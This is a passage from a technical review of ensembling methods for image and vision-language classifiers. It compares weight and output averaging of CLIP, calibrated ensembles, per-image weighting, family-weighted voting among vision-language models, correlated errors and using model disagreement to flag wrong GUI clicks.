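| Mean of the five shifts | 58.4% | 53.7% | 60.6% | 60.2% |

Averaging weights is only 0.4 points more accurate on average than averaging outputs, and it does worse on ImageNet-R. Averaging outputs, the true ensemble, therefore keeps nearly all of the benefit but takes twice the computation per image. Both averages are more accurate than either of their members on three shifts, but less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. That shortfall depends on the choice of $\alpha$. With the same architecture and an equal mix of weights, Wortsman and colleagues reached 78.7% on ImageNet-R and 52.2% on ImageNet-A, above zero-shot CLIP on both, with an ImageNet accuracy of 81.7%.

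### CLIP with an independently trained network

A fine-tuned CLIP model starts from the zero-shot model's parameters, so combining the two could be a special case. In their appendix, Wortsman and colleagues therefore also combine zero-shot CLIP with each of two EfficientNets trained by Noisy Student, a method that uses ImageNet's labels and extra images labelled by another network. Because the architectures differ, only the models' outputs can be averaged. Each ensemble below gives both members equal weight.

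| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | EfficientNet-B6 | B6 and CLIP | EfficientNet-L2 | L2 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.5% | 86.2% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 80.8% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 65.6% | 89.2% | 74.6% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 47.8% | 63.8% | 47.6% | 63.4% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 58.3% | 69.3% | 69.8% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 62.3% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 86.5% |
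| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4% | 62.3% | 75.9% | 71.5% | 78.8% |

The ensemble with B6 beats its better member on all five shifts, and the ensemble with L2 does so on four, so an ensemble's members evidently don't need to share parameters for it to outperform them. CLIP's scores differ by up to 0.6 points between the paper's tables.

About 70% to 90% of the ensemble's gain over its ImageNet-trained member comes from having CLIP available. With B6 and CLIP, always using the better member on each test set would average 74.9% under shift, 12.5 points above B6 alone, and the ensemble adds only 1.0 point to that. For L2, picking the better member gains 5.5 points and ensembling adds another 1.7. For WiSE-FT, the figures are 6.1 and 2.2. But the ensemble doesn't require knowing in advance which member is better on the new images, which is usually unknown in practice.

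A fixed average can favor the better model on each test set if that model has the larger margin between its two highest logits. Using the version with a new head, Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model had the larger margin on ImageNet and zero-shot CLIP had the larger one under shift. When the two disagreed, the average matched CLIP's answer more often on every shift except ImageNetV2, the one closest to ImageNet.

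### Calibrating the members on ordinary images

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, tested a simple way to put the two members' confidence on the same scale:

1. Take a standard model and a "robust" one that does better under shift but worse on ordinary images.
2. Choose a temperature for each, so that its average confidence on ordinary validation images equals its accuracy there.
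3. Average the two models' probabilities with equal weight.

No step requires images from the shifted distribution. For ImageNet, the ensemble combined fine-tuned CLIP with zero-shot CLIP. On other datasets, the robust model came from other methods, such as training only a new head. The 11 natural shifts included satellite data from Africa for models trained on other continents, bear species absent from the training data, and portraits of people in hats for models trained only on portraits of bareheaded people.

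| Mean over the natural shifts | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble matched or beat its better member on 10 of the 11 shifts. It also did better than ensembles of two standard models or two robust models, so the gain came from combining different kinds of model.

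Kumar and colleagues explain in two steps why calibrating on ordinary images can be enough. Suppose first that, among images of any one class, the outputs $s$ of the standard model and $r$ of the robust model are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y \mid r, s) \propto \frac{P(y \mid r)\,P(y \mid s)}{P(y)}.$$

If the classes are equally common and both models are calibrated, the best way to combine the models is to multiply their probabilities, which is the same as adding their logits.

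The second step is to show that the summed logits still favour the same class when a shift weakens every cue equally. Say the robust model's logits favour "fox" over "coyote" by 1.0 and the standard model's favour "coyote" by 0.6, so the sum favours "fox" by 0.4. If the shift makes every cue half as informative, the correct margins are 0.5 and 0.3. Both models are now overconfident, but the correct sum still favours "fox", by 0.2, because the choice depends only on the models' relative confidence. A shift may also remove the standard model's special cues altogether. In the idealised case, its logits then favour no class, and the robust model alone determines the prediction.

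The argument fails if the shift weakens one model's cues more than the other's. Suppose the standard model favours "coyote" by 1.4, the robust model favours "fox" by 1.0, and the shift has halved the value of only the standard model's cues. The ensemble answers "coyote", but the standard model's margin should be only 0.7, so the correct margins favour "fox". Kumar and colleagues' measurements suggest that this happens. After calibration on ordinary images, expected calibration error under shift was 11.3% for the standard models and 6.8% for the robust ones. The independence assumption is also doubtful for two models derived from the same CLIP model, so although the theory makes the results less surprising, it doesn't guarantee them.

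It does correctly predict one kind of failure. If a cue points to the wrong class under shift, as the background does in Waterbirds, the ensemble's accuracy should fall between its members', and it did on all three datasets of this kind. Including these datasets, the ensemble's mean shifted accuracy over 14 test sets was 74.7%, practically the same as the robust models' 74.6%. Leaving out the calibration lowered it to 73.1%. Choosing the members' weights to maximise ordinary accuracy lowered it further, to 72.1%, presumably because that favours the standard model.

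### When two wrong members make a right ensemble

When two ResNet-50s both misclassify an ordinary image, their average is rarely right. But when Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) applied WiSE-FT to the five ImageNet shifts in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, they found a substantial number of images that the average classified correctly and both members got wrong. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the average beat its better member, but it would have been less accurate than that member if it had also got these images wrong.

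Their explanation uses a dog with brown fur standing on grass. In the training images, camels have brown fur and cows stand on grass. One model relies on shape and background, and gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other relies on shape and fur, and gives scores of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly puts dog first. This works because shape supports "dog" in both models, while the misleading cues support different wrong classes.

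Lin and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model with three classes. Each member of the ensemble uses two stable cues, which always indicate the right class, and three unstable ones. Under shift, each unstable cue has probability $p$ of pointing to a class chosen uniformly at random. A member always fails if all three of its unstable cues point to the same wrong class, since they outnumber the two stable ones. If the members share no cues, their ensemble has four stable cues and six unstable ones, so at least five of the six usually have to agree on a wrong class for the ensemble to fail.

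The difference is large. With $p=1$ and ties settled at random, a member errs on 5/27 of images, or 18.5%, and the ensemble on 4.8%. (The paper's formula gives 11.1% for a single member. It seems to treat ties differently there from the way it treats them in the ensemble's formula, which agrees with the 4.8%.)

An experiment with handwritten digits shows the effect in trained networks. Each image had 32 coloured patches, and in training every patch's colour predicted the digit. At the mildest shift tested, two networks that differed only in their random seed scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. The patches are equally simple, so networks with different seeds can learn different ones. With only one coloured cue, both networks learned it and the ensemble gained little. Teney and colleagues' collages contained one cue much simpler than the rest, which may explain why all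 of their networks learned the same shortcut.

The same theory gives a reason why averaging weights can beat averaging outputs. In Lin and colleagues' simplified network, a cue that both members use counts twice as much as an unshared cue with output averaging, and four times as much with weight averaging. The extra emphasis on shared cues helps if they are mostly stable and can hurt if they are mostly unstable. If the members share no cues, the two methods give the same result. The small, inconsistent differences that Zhu and colleagues measured are compatible with this theory but don't test it.

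Lin and colleagues also found that fully fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident on shifted images. On ImageNet-A, its accuracy was only 37%, but its average confidence was above 70%. This is compatible with Wortsman and colleagues' finding about margins, which concerned the version with only a new head. A temperature fitted on ordinary images did not fix the overconfidence. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP with label smoothing and with blended pairs of images, both of which discourage overconfidence, and averaged the weights as before. Mean accuracy over the five shifts rose from 63.0% to 64.9%, and accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 52.2% to 58.2%. The new fine-tuned member was 2.8 points better under shift than the old one, which could account for some of the gain. But scaling down the old member's weights worked nearly as well, so most of the gain probably comes from better-matched confidence.

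### A separate weight for each image

The best fixed mix differs between ordinary and shifted images. With CLIP ViT-B/16, Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy peaked at $\alpha=0.5$ and shifted accuracy at $\alpha=0.3$. Using $\alpha=0.5$ lowered shifted accuracy by 1.6 points from its peak, and using $\alpha=0.3$ lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 points.

Their method, variance reduction fine-tuning, sets the weight separately for every image. It first collects the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and zero-shot CLIP gets wrong. For a new image, it computes the distance $d$ between the image's features and those of its near neighbours in this collection. (To limit the effect of bad labels, it uses a neighbour at a fixed rank instead of the very nearest.) The fine-tuned model then receives the weight

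$$\omega = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d-a)/b}},$$

and zero-shot CLIP receives the rest. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from ordinary validation images.

With the values that Zhu and colleagues plot, $a=1.5$ and $b=0.6$, the fine-tuned model gets 86% of the weight for an image at distance 0.4 and 45% for one at distance 1.63. These distances are roughly the extremes they observed, so neither model ever gets all the weight. The closest images were mostly of particular species, such as newts and butterflies, which ImageNet covers in detail. The most distant were tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

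This ensemble scored 82.3% on ImageNet and 61.8% under shift, compared with 82.2% and 60.2% for the fixed output average. It beat both members on every shift except ImageNet-A, where zero-shot CLIP was 1.7 points better. Judging by the 1.6 points lost at $\alpha=0.5$, a fixed mix chosen for shifted images would also have reached about 61.8% under shift, but this method does so without losing ordinary accuracy or needing shifted images for tuning. The main comparison leaves out Kumar and colleagues' calibrated average and uses a mix tuned for ordinary accuracy, which they had found to do worse under shift.

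Zhu and colleagues also tried sending each image to only one of the two models, depending on whether a detector judged it to be ordinary or shifted. With the best of five detectors, this reached 58.4% accuracy under shift, the same as zero-shot CLIP alone. Averaging the two models' predictions with the right weights was 3.4 points more accurate, so some of the ensemble's accuracy comes from combining the predictions.

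### Does the average count as more robust?

On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' line gives a rough answer:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 70.5% | 64.8% | 5.7 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 86.2% | 76.8% | 75.5% | 1.3 |
| Their weight average | 86.8% | 79.5% | 76.1% | 3.4 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 86.5% | 77.7% | 75.8% | 1.9 |
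| B6 and CLIP | 86.2% | 78.7% | 75.5% | 3.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3% | 80.8% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| L2 and CLIP | 87.4% | 80.6% | 76.8% | 3.8 |

Every average has more effective robustness than its ImageNet-trained member and less than zero-shot CLIP, falling slightly below the midpoint of the two. The straight-line trend is less reliable for such accurate models, but a trend fitted on the logit scale would probably give the same order. The averages are about ten points better than CLIP on ImageNet but often only a few points better on the other four shifts. Their effective robustness on those shifts is therefore usually also below CLIP's, unless the trend is nearly flat.

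Averaging a fine-tuned model with zero-shot CLIP still counts as a successful treatment by Taori and colleagues' test, because it raises accuracy under shift and leaves the model above the trend. But the effective robustness came from CLIP, and averaging preserved about half of it. Averaging adds accuracy on both kinds of image, much as it does for networks trained only on ImageNet.

A larger single model can do better under shift than a small model averaged with its fine-tuned version. Averaging the weights of the small CLIP model and its fine-tuned version gives 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 63.0% on the five shifts. The large CLIP model without fine-tuning reaches 76.6% on ImageNet but 73.4% on the shifts. Another alternative is to adapt a single model to the test images. On ImageNet-A, the adapted CLIP ViT-B/16 in Huang and colleagues' 2026 comparison did about as well as Lin and colleagues'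 improved average.

Fine-tuning also helps less when the zero-shot model is already strong. BASIC-L, a much larger image-text model, scores 85.6% on ImageNet and 84.1% on the five shifts without fine-tuning. Averaging it equally with its fine-tuned version raised ImageNet accuracy to 87.9% but lowered accuracy on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A. When the fine-tuned version had only a tenth of the weight, the average beat zero-shot BASIC-L on ImageNet and all five shifts.

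## Combining independently built pretrained models

Thousands of trained image models are free to download, so anyone can assemble an ensemble without training a network. The members would often come from different developers, unlike CLIP and its fine-tuned copy. Such models still fail on different images, but plain averaging or voting uses only a small part of that difference. Methods that use more of it usually need labelled examples from the new task.

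### What a weaker model gets right

Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, drew 466 random pairs from 301 ImageNet models. For each pair, they counted the validation images that one model classified correctly and the other misclassified. Even models up to 20 points less accurate than their partner were right on about 2% of images that the partner got wrong.

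Roth and colleagues compare this share with random guessing, which would correct only about 0.1% of images when there are 1,000 classes. A comparison with independent errors is more demanding. If models with 85% and 65% accuracy made independent errors, the weaker model would be right and the stronger one wrong on 9.75% of images, about five times the observed share.

The 2% would also be hard to use. With a gap of 20 points, exactly one of the two models is correct on about 24% of images, and their average would have to be correct on 92% of those just to match the stronger model. Even a method that always picked the correct model on those images would gain only two points over the stronger model.

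The correct answers that only the weaker model gives tend to fall in a few classes with related meanings. Those that only the stronger model gives spread over more classes, as do the weaker model's when the two are closer in accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found similar specialization between CLIP-S and ResNet-50, but the models here were trained on the same dataset.

Roth and colleagues wanted to transfer this knowledge into a single network instead of running two. Their method trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. To preserve what the student has already learned, the method uses the teacher's output only on images where the teacher is more confident, and the output of a frozen copy of the original student on the rest. In the main version, the more confident model is the one that assigns a higher probability to the correct class, which requires labels.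 Another version compares the models' top probabilities and needs no labels.

With ordinary distillation, in which the student always imitates the teacher, 32.5% of teachers improved a typical student, compared with 92.5% with the divided data. The gains were small. Eight students trained on all of ImageNet gained between 0.15 and 0.65 points on average, and three teachers used in turn raised one student by 1.04 points. But a ConvNeXt network with 84.6% accuracy gained 0.26 points from a teacher almost five points less accurate, and classifying an image still takes only one network's computation.

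In the version without labels, confidence usually identified the right model. It picked the teacher on 72% of the images that only the teacher got right, and on 9% of those that only the student got right. Both models had probably seen these images in training, because they were the ones used for the transfer, so confidence may be less reliable on new photographs.

### Nine versions of CLIP

Rodriguez-Opazo, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Synergy and Diversity in CLIP*, combined nine CLIP models with different image networks, or backbones. Five were ResNets and four were vision transformers. They describe all nine as trained on the same data with the same objective, which leaves architecture and size as the main differences. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the zero-shot results were:

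| Classifier | Correct images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best ResNet | 36,963 | 73.9% |
| Best vision transformer | 38,285 | 76.6% |
| Oracle over the five ResNets | 42,426 | 84.9% |
| Oracle over the four transformers | 42,276 | 84.6% |
| Oracle over all nine | 44,506 | 89.0% |

The oracle is 12.4 points more accurate than the best model, but oracle accuracy cannot fall as models are added. The figures from the 82-model comparison imply an oracle accuracy of 87.1% for two models, zero-shot CLIP-L and an ordinary ResNet-50. Adding one model trained on different data to CLIP-L therefore raises oracle accuracy almost as much as adding eight more versions of CLIP.

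Oracle accuracy can be more misleading when there are few classes. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes of satellite images, oracle accuracy was 43.5 points higher than the best backbone's accuracy. Nine models guessing at random among ten classes would each have an accuracy of 10%, but their oracle accuracy would be 61%. Much of the gap on EuroSAT may therefore be due to chance.

Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues then tested how much an ensemble can gain from these differences. They compared several ensemble methods with the best single backbone on each of 21 datasets. The table shows the mean gain in points, first for zero-shot models and then for models with a linear classifier trained on each dataset.

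| Method | Zero-shot | With trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Average of the logits | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| One learned weight per backbone | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Learned weights for each image | +9.1 | +1.6 |

(For the zero-shot average, the paper's text gives 1.3 points, apparently taken from the results with trained classifiers.)

The best backbone varied between datasets, so identifying it requires labels. Plain averaging needs no labels and still did slightly better than the best backbone on average, though the result ranged from 4.1 points worse to 6.7 points better.

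The last method trains a small network, the Neural Logit Controller, on labelled images from the target dataset. It takes the features of all nine backbones as input, assigns each backbone a weight, and sums the weighted logits. On EuroSAT, it scored 39.1 points higher than the best zero-shot backbone.

Most of the 9.1-point average gain probably comes from those labels. When each backbone already had a classifier trained on the target dataset, weights chosen for each image gained 1.6 points, no more than one fixed weight per backbone did. Someone facing an unexpected shift has no labels for training the classifiers or choosing the weights. When labels are available, the results suggest that an ensemble can save computation, since a weighted ensemble of the four backbones that need the least computation beat the best single backbone with fewer operations.

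Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues also conclude that architecture makes CLIP models differ more than training data does, the opposite of what the 82-model comparison suggests. They measure diversity as

$$1 - \frac{\text{images that all members get right}}{\text{images that at least one member gets right}},$$

and this measure also rises when members merely differ in accuracy. The smallest of the four transformers is right on 31,675 ImageNet images and the second largest on 37,771. Even if the larger one were right wherever the smaller one is, their diversity would be 16%. The architecture test used three transformers of different sizes, while the data test kept the transformer the same and changed only the collection of captioned images. Two such collections are also much more alike than ImageNet and the web.

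### Routing images between experts

An ensemble can also send each image to one model. *MLLM-Routed Heterogeneous Ensembles for Robust Cross-Dataset Image Classification* (Perkins, Squires and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma-4-12B, a language model that accepts images, to choose the model. The candidates are ResNets, CLIP and DINO (a family of networks that learn from images without labels or captions).

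Each expert was trained on a mix of CIFAR-10, faces showing seven emotions, EuroSAT and medical scans of 11 organs, with 70% of its training images from one of the four. The router takes as input the image and measurements of its blur, brightness, contrast and noise. It labels the image as general, facial, geographic or medical and sends it to the matching expert, or labels it as unsure and sends it to the model with the best overall validation accuracy.

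Perkins and colleagues report that this router performs comparably to ones trained for the task, and that changing its prompt can extend it to a new domain without retraining. But distinguishing a satellite picture from a face is much easier than predicting which of two models will recognise a particular fox. All four kinds of image were also in the training data, so the experiment doesn't test natural shift.

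Zhu and colleagues found routing worse than averaging on the harder problem of choosing between zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP for each image. Routing avoids running every expert, but here it requires running a language model with 12 billion parameters on every image, which may well take more compute than running all the experts.

### Joining CLIP with DINO

DINO seems a promising partner for CLIP because its training uses no text. It has no class names, however, so it can't classify anything by itself. Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, borrow the class names from CLIP. For a batch of $B$ test images, let $c_i$ and $d_i$ be the CLIP and DINO features of image $i$, and let $t_k$ be CLIP's encoding of the name of class $k$. Before rescaling, the DINO prototype for that class is

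$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(c_i\cdot t_k)\,d_i.$$

Each class's prototype is a sum of the images' DINO features, with each image weighted by CLIP's score for how well it matches the class name. DINO then scores every image by its similarity to each prototype, and the ensemble averages DINO's logits with CLIP's.

The formula shows how independent the two members are. If CLIP misclassifies one fox but correctly classifies similar foxes, DINO can correct the mistake. If CLIP classifies every fox in the batch as a coyote, the coyote prototype will be built mostly from fox images, and DINO will probably repeat the error.

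The full method, CDIM, also adapts CLIP to the test images, so a better score doesn't by itself show that combining the models helped. This test-time adaptation changes a trained model using unlabelled test images as they arrive. A common form, TENT, adjusts a few parameters to make each prediction more confident, which also strengthens confident mistakes. CDIM replaces this objective with one that ignores the least certain images and keeps the predictions spread over many classes. It also corrects the output when some classes come up too often.

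On ImageNet-C, the expected calibration error separates some of these effects:

| Method | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| CLIP with TENT | 0.400 |
| CLIP with TENT, plus DINO | 0.210 |
| CLIP with the new objective, without DINO | 0.101 |
| Full method | 0.048 |

Changing the adaptation objective cut calibration error by three quarters, whereas adding DINO as a second model cut it by about half. The same ranking may not hold for accuracy.

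CDIM was more accurate than the best competing method for adapting CLIP, by 4.8 points on ImageNet-C, 3.5 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on corrupted CIFAR-100. All three benchmarks use synthetic corruptions, and CLIP with TENT reached only 25.2% on ImageNet-C at the highest strength. DINO may not have the same advantage on ordinary photographs from a new source. Wortsman and colleagues' average of zero-shot CLIP and EfficientNet-L2 remains better evidence about natural shift because it involves no adaptation.

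### Seventeen models and fewer than three effective voters

A newer kind of vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how similar independently developed models of this kind are. It covers 17 models from eight families, where a family is a line of related models such as Qwen2.5-VL. It doesn't test natural shift.

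The main benchmark, VQAv2, has questions such as how many objects a photograph shows. Bugaud used 20,001 of them and scored each model's answer against the answers of ten people. The correlation between two models' scores across the questions averaged 0.67 for models in the same family and 0.53 for models from different families.

Bugaud summarises these correlations with the participation ratio. Put the correlations between $M$ models in a table with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_M$ be the eigenvalues of this matrix. They measure how much of the models' variation lies along each of $M$ independent directions. In its standard form, the participation ratio is

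$$\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{M^2}{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between models $i$ and $j$. Unrelated models give a ratio of $M$, and perfectly correlated ones give 1.

Suppose models A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.2 with model C. The squared entries of the table add up to 3 + 2 × (0.64 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 4.44. The ratio is then 9/4.44, or about 2.0, so the three models count as about two.

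Bugaud reports a ratio of 2.86 for the 17 models, and the published averages and spreads of the correlations give almost the same value, 2.89. By the same calculation, the ratio would rise only to 3.05 if every pair were no more similar than models from different families, so families explain little of the loss. The models count as about three mainly because all of them tend to fail on the same questions.

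The participation ratio even overstates how much averaging can achieve. The variance of an average of $M$ equally variable scores with mean correlation $\bar r$ equals that of

$$\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\bar r}$$

independent scores. With the mean correlation of about 0.55 in this experiment, that number is 1.7. On the other hand, part of the correlation comes from the questions. When the ten people disagree about an answer, every model loses marks, however different the models are.

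*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern with another measure. Six vision-language models tended to ignore the relevant part of the image on the same questions, with a mean rank correlation of 0.51 between models from the same family and 0.37 between models from different families. The experiment measured how blurring changes an answer, so it doesn't show that the models make the same errors.

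### Giving each family one vote

If five of the 17 models come from one family, a mistake they share gets five votes. Suppose those five predict "three" and four models from four other families predict "four". A plain vote chooses "three", although only one family predicted it.

Bugaud's basic remedy takes a vote within each family, then gives the family one vote for the winning answer. Both votes are weighted by accuracy, with weight $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a model or family that is right with probability $p$. One variant raises the family weights to a power to give strong families more influence. A milder variant keeps all 17 votes but divides each by the size of the family to the power 0.4 and multiplies it by the accuracy of the family's best member. The division alone would reduce the combined weight of the five Qwen2.5-VL models from five votes to about 2.6.

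The last remedy is a trained classifier that scores each candidate answer using features such as how many models and model families support that answer and how accurate they are.

| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| Majority vote | 86.25% | 85.67% | 63.72% |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| One vote per family | 86.57% | 85.27% | 64.18% |
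| Sharper family vote | 87.19% | 85.27% | 64.27% |
| Softer family correction | 86.87% | 86.07% | 64.33% |
| Trained scoring of answers | 87.38% | 86.48% | 66.47% |
| Oracle | 95.06% | 94.18% | 83.39% |

On VQAv2, the accuracy-weighted vote recovers only 0.4 of the 8.8 points between the best model and the oracle. An ensemble probably can't recover all 8.8 points, because a third of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and on those the oracle usually gets credit if any two models disagree. The vote recovers 3.0 of 11.3 points on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, but it does worse than the best model on GQA, whose questions combine several facts about a scene.

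Bugaud emphasises a "misleading" group, the 2.5% of VQAv2 questions that the best model gets right and the accuracy-weighted vote gets wrong. That vote scores 0% on the group by definition. Giving each family one vote scores 26% on these questions but loses 1.5 points on the much larger group that both the best model and the accuracy-weighted vote got right. As a result, overall accuracy falls from 86.70% to 86.57%.

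The softer correction beat the weighted vote on all three benchmarks, but by at most 0.31 points. The trained classifier gained more, especially on GQA, but it needs labelled questions. Bugaud acknowledges that even the paper's "training-free" methods take their weights from accuracies on the evaluation questions.

Leaving models out worked about as well as correcting the votes for the models' similarity. Eight models, one from each family, reached 86.63% with an accuracy-weighted vote, and four models from four families reached 87.19%, the same as the sharper family vote over all 17. Choosing a few strong models from different families may work better than collecting many and correcting for their similarity.

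### Do better models share more errors?

There would be less reason to combine models if they became more alike as they improved. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard with four-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

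More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers. In a regression on the Helm data, the expected agreement between two models from different companies was 60% if both had average accuracy and 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only two points. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that the models differ, since two Helm models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

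Wrong official answers could explain part of the trend. Like wrong labels in ImageNet, they make accurate models appear to share mistakes. As models improve, questions with wrong answers make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

The same statistic can be estimated for one pair of very accurate image models from Vasudevan and colleagues' comparison of their transformer with Greedy Soups. There were about 467 images that both models got wrong, and the panel reviewed 28 on which their wrong answers differed. If there were no others, the models gave the same wrong answer on 94% of the images that both got wrong. This is far above chance with 1,000 classes, but many of the shared "mistakes" were probably correct answers or label problems.

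Testing whether agreement rises with accuracy in image models would take many pairs at different levels of accuracy, with corrected labels, rather than one pair. Whether accurate models fail on the same images is a separate question. The transformer and Greedy Soups have a kappa of only 0.46, while two ResNet-50s with different seeds have 0.77, so the more accurate pair shares fewer of its failures here. But when both models give the same wrong answer, averaging can't correct it, and there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

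### Disagreement as an alarm

Even when a second model doesn't improve the answer, its disagreement with the first can be a sign that the answer is wrong. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) tested this in *From Seeing to Reporting* by giving models a screenshot and an instruction and asking them to return the point to click.

GPT-6.1 missed the target on 23 of 260 items. For each item, the researchers obtained a second click, either from GPT-6.1 again or from Gemini 3.8 Flash. They set the item aside if the two clicks were further apart than 1.5% of the screenshot's longer side. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

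| Source of the second click | Items set aside | Misses caught | Correct clicks set aside | Miss rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 again | 11 | 4 | 7 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37 | 14 | 23 | 4.0% |

Gemini caught 14 misses and the repeat call caught four, but Gemini set aside more than three times as many items. For both methods, a little over a third of the items set aside were misses. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the distance so that each method set aside about 18 items, Gemini caught nine misses and the repeat call caught six. Using a second model still seems more useful than repeating the call, though a difference of three items could easily be chance.

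The advantage also shrank when each model viewed an enlarged part of the screen before choosing where to click. GPT-6.1 then missed 20 targets. A second call to GPT-6.1 caught 10 of these misses and set aside 15 items, while a call to Gemini caught 14 and set aside 32. Whether catching four more misses justifies 17 more interruptions depends on how much harm a wrong click does.

Shi and colleagues also tried to improve the clicks themselves, on 600 new items. Each model enlarged part of the screen before choosing its point. In the most elaborate method, a model scored the candidate points and compared them when they disagreed.

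| Method | Misses | Items with no correct candidate | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 once | 82 | 82 | $0.0085 |
| GPT-6.1 three times, with a vote | 76 | 62 | $0.0255 |
| Three different models, with a vote | 74 | 43 | $0.0205 |
| Three different models, with scoring and comparison | 56 | 43 | $0.0273 |

GPT-6.1, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5.5 together produced at least one correct candidate on 19 more items than three attempts by GPT-6.1 did. A plain vote reduced misses by only two. Scoring and comparing the candidates removed another 18 misses without using any labels from the task, so in this case a better selection method recovered much of the gain that the vote had missed.

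A single model came fairly close to the three-model method by first choosing which part of the screen to enlarge and then clicking. It missed 69 targets at $0.0117 per item. The three-model method missed 13 fewer at 2.3 times the cost, and the confidence interval for the difference in misses reached zero.
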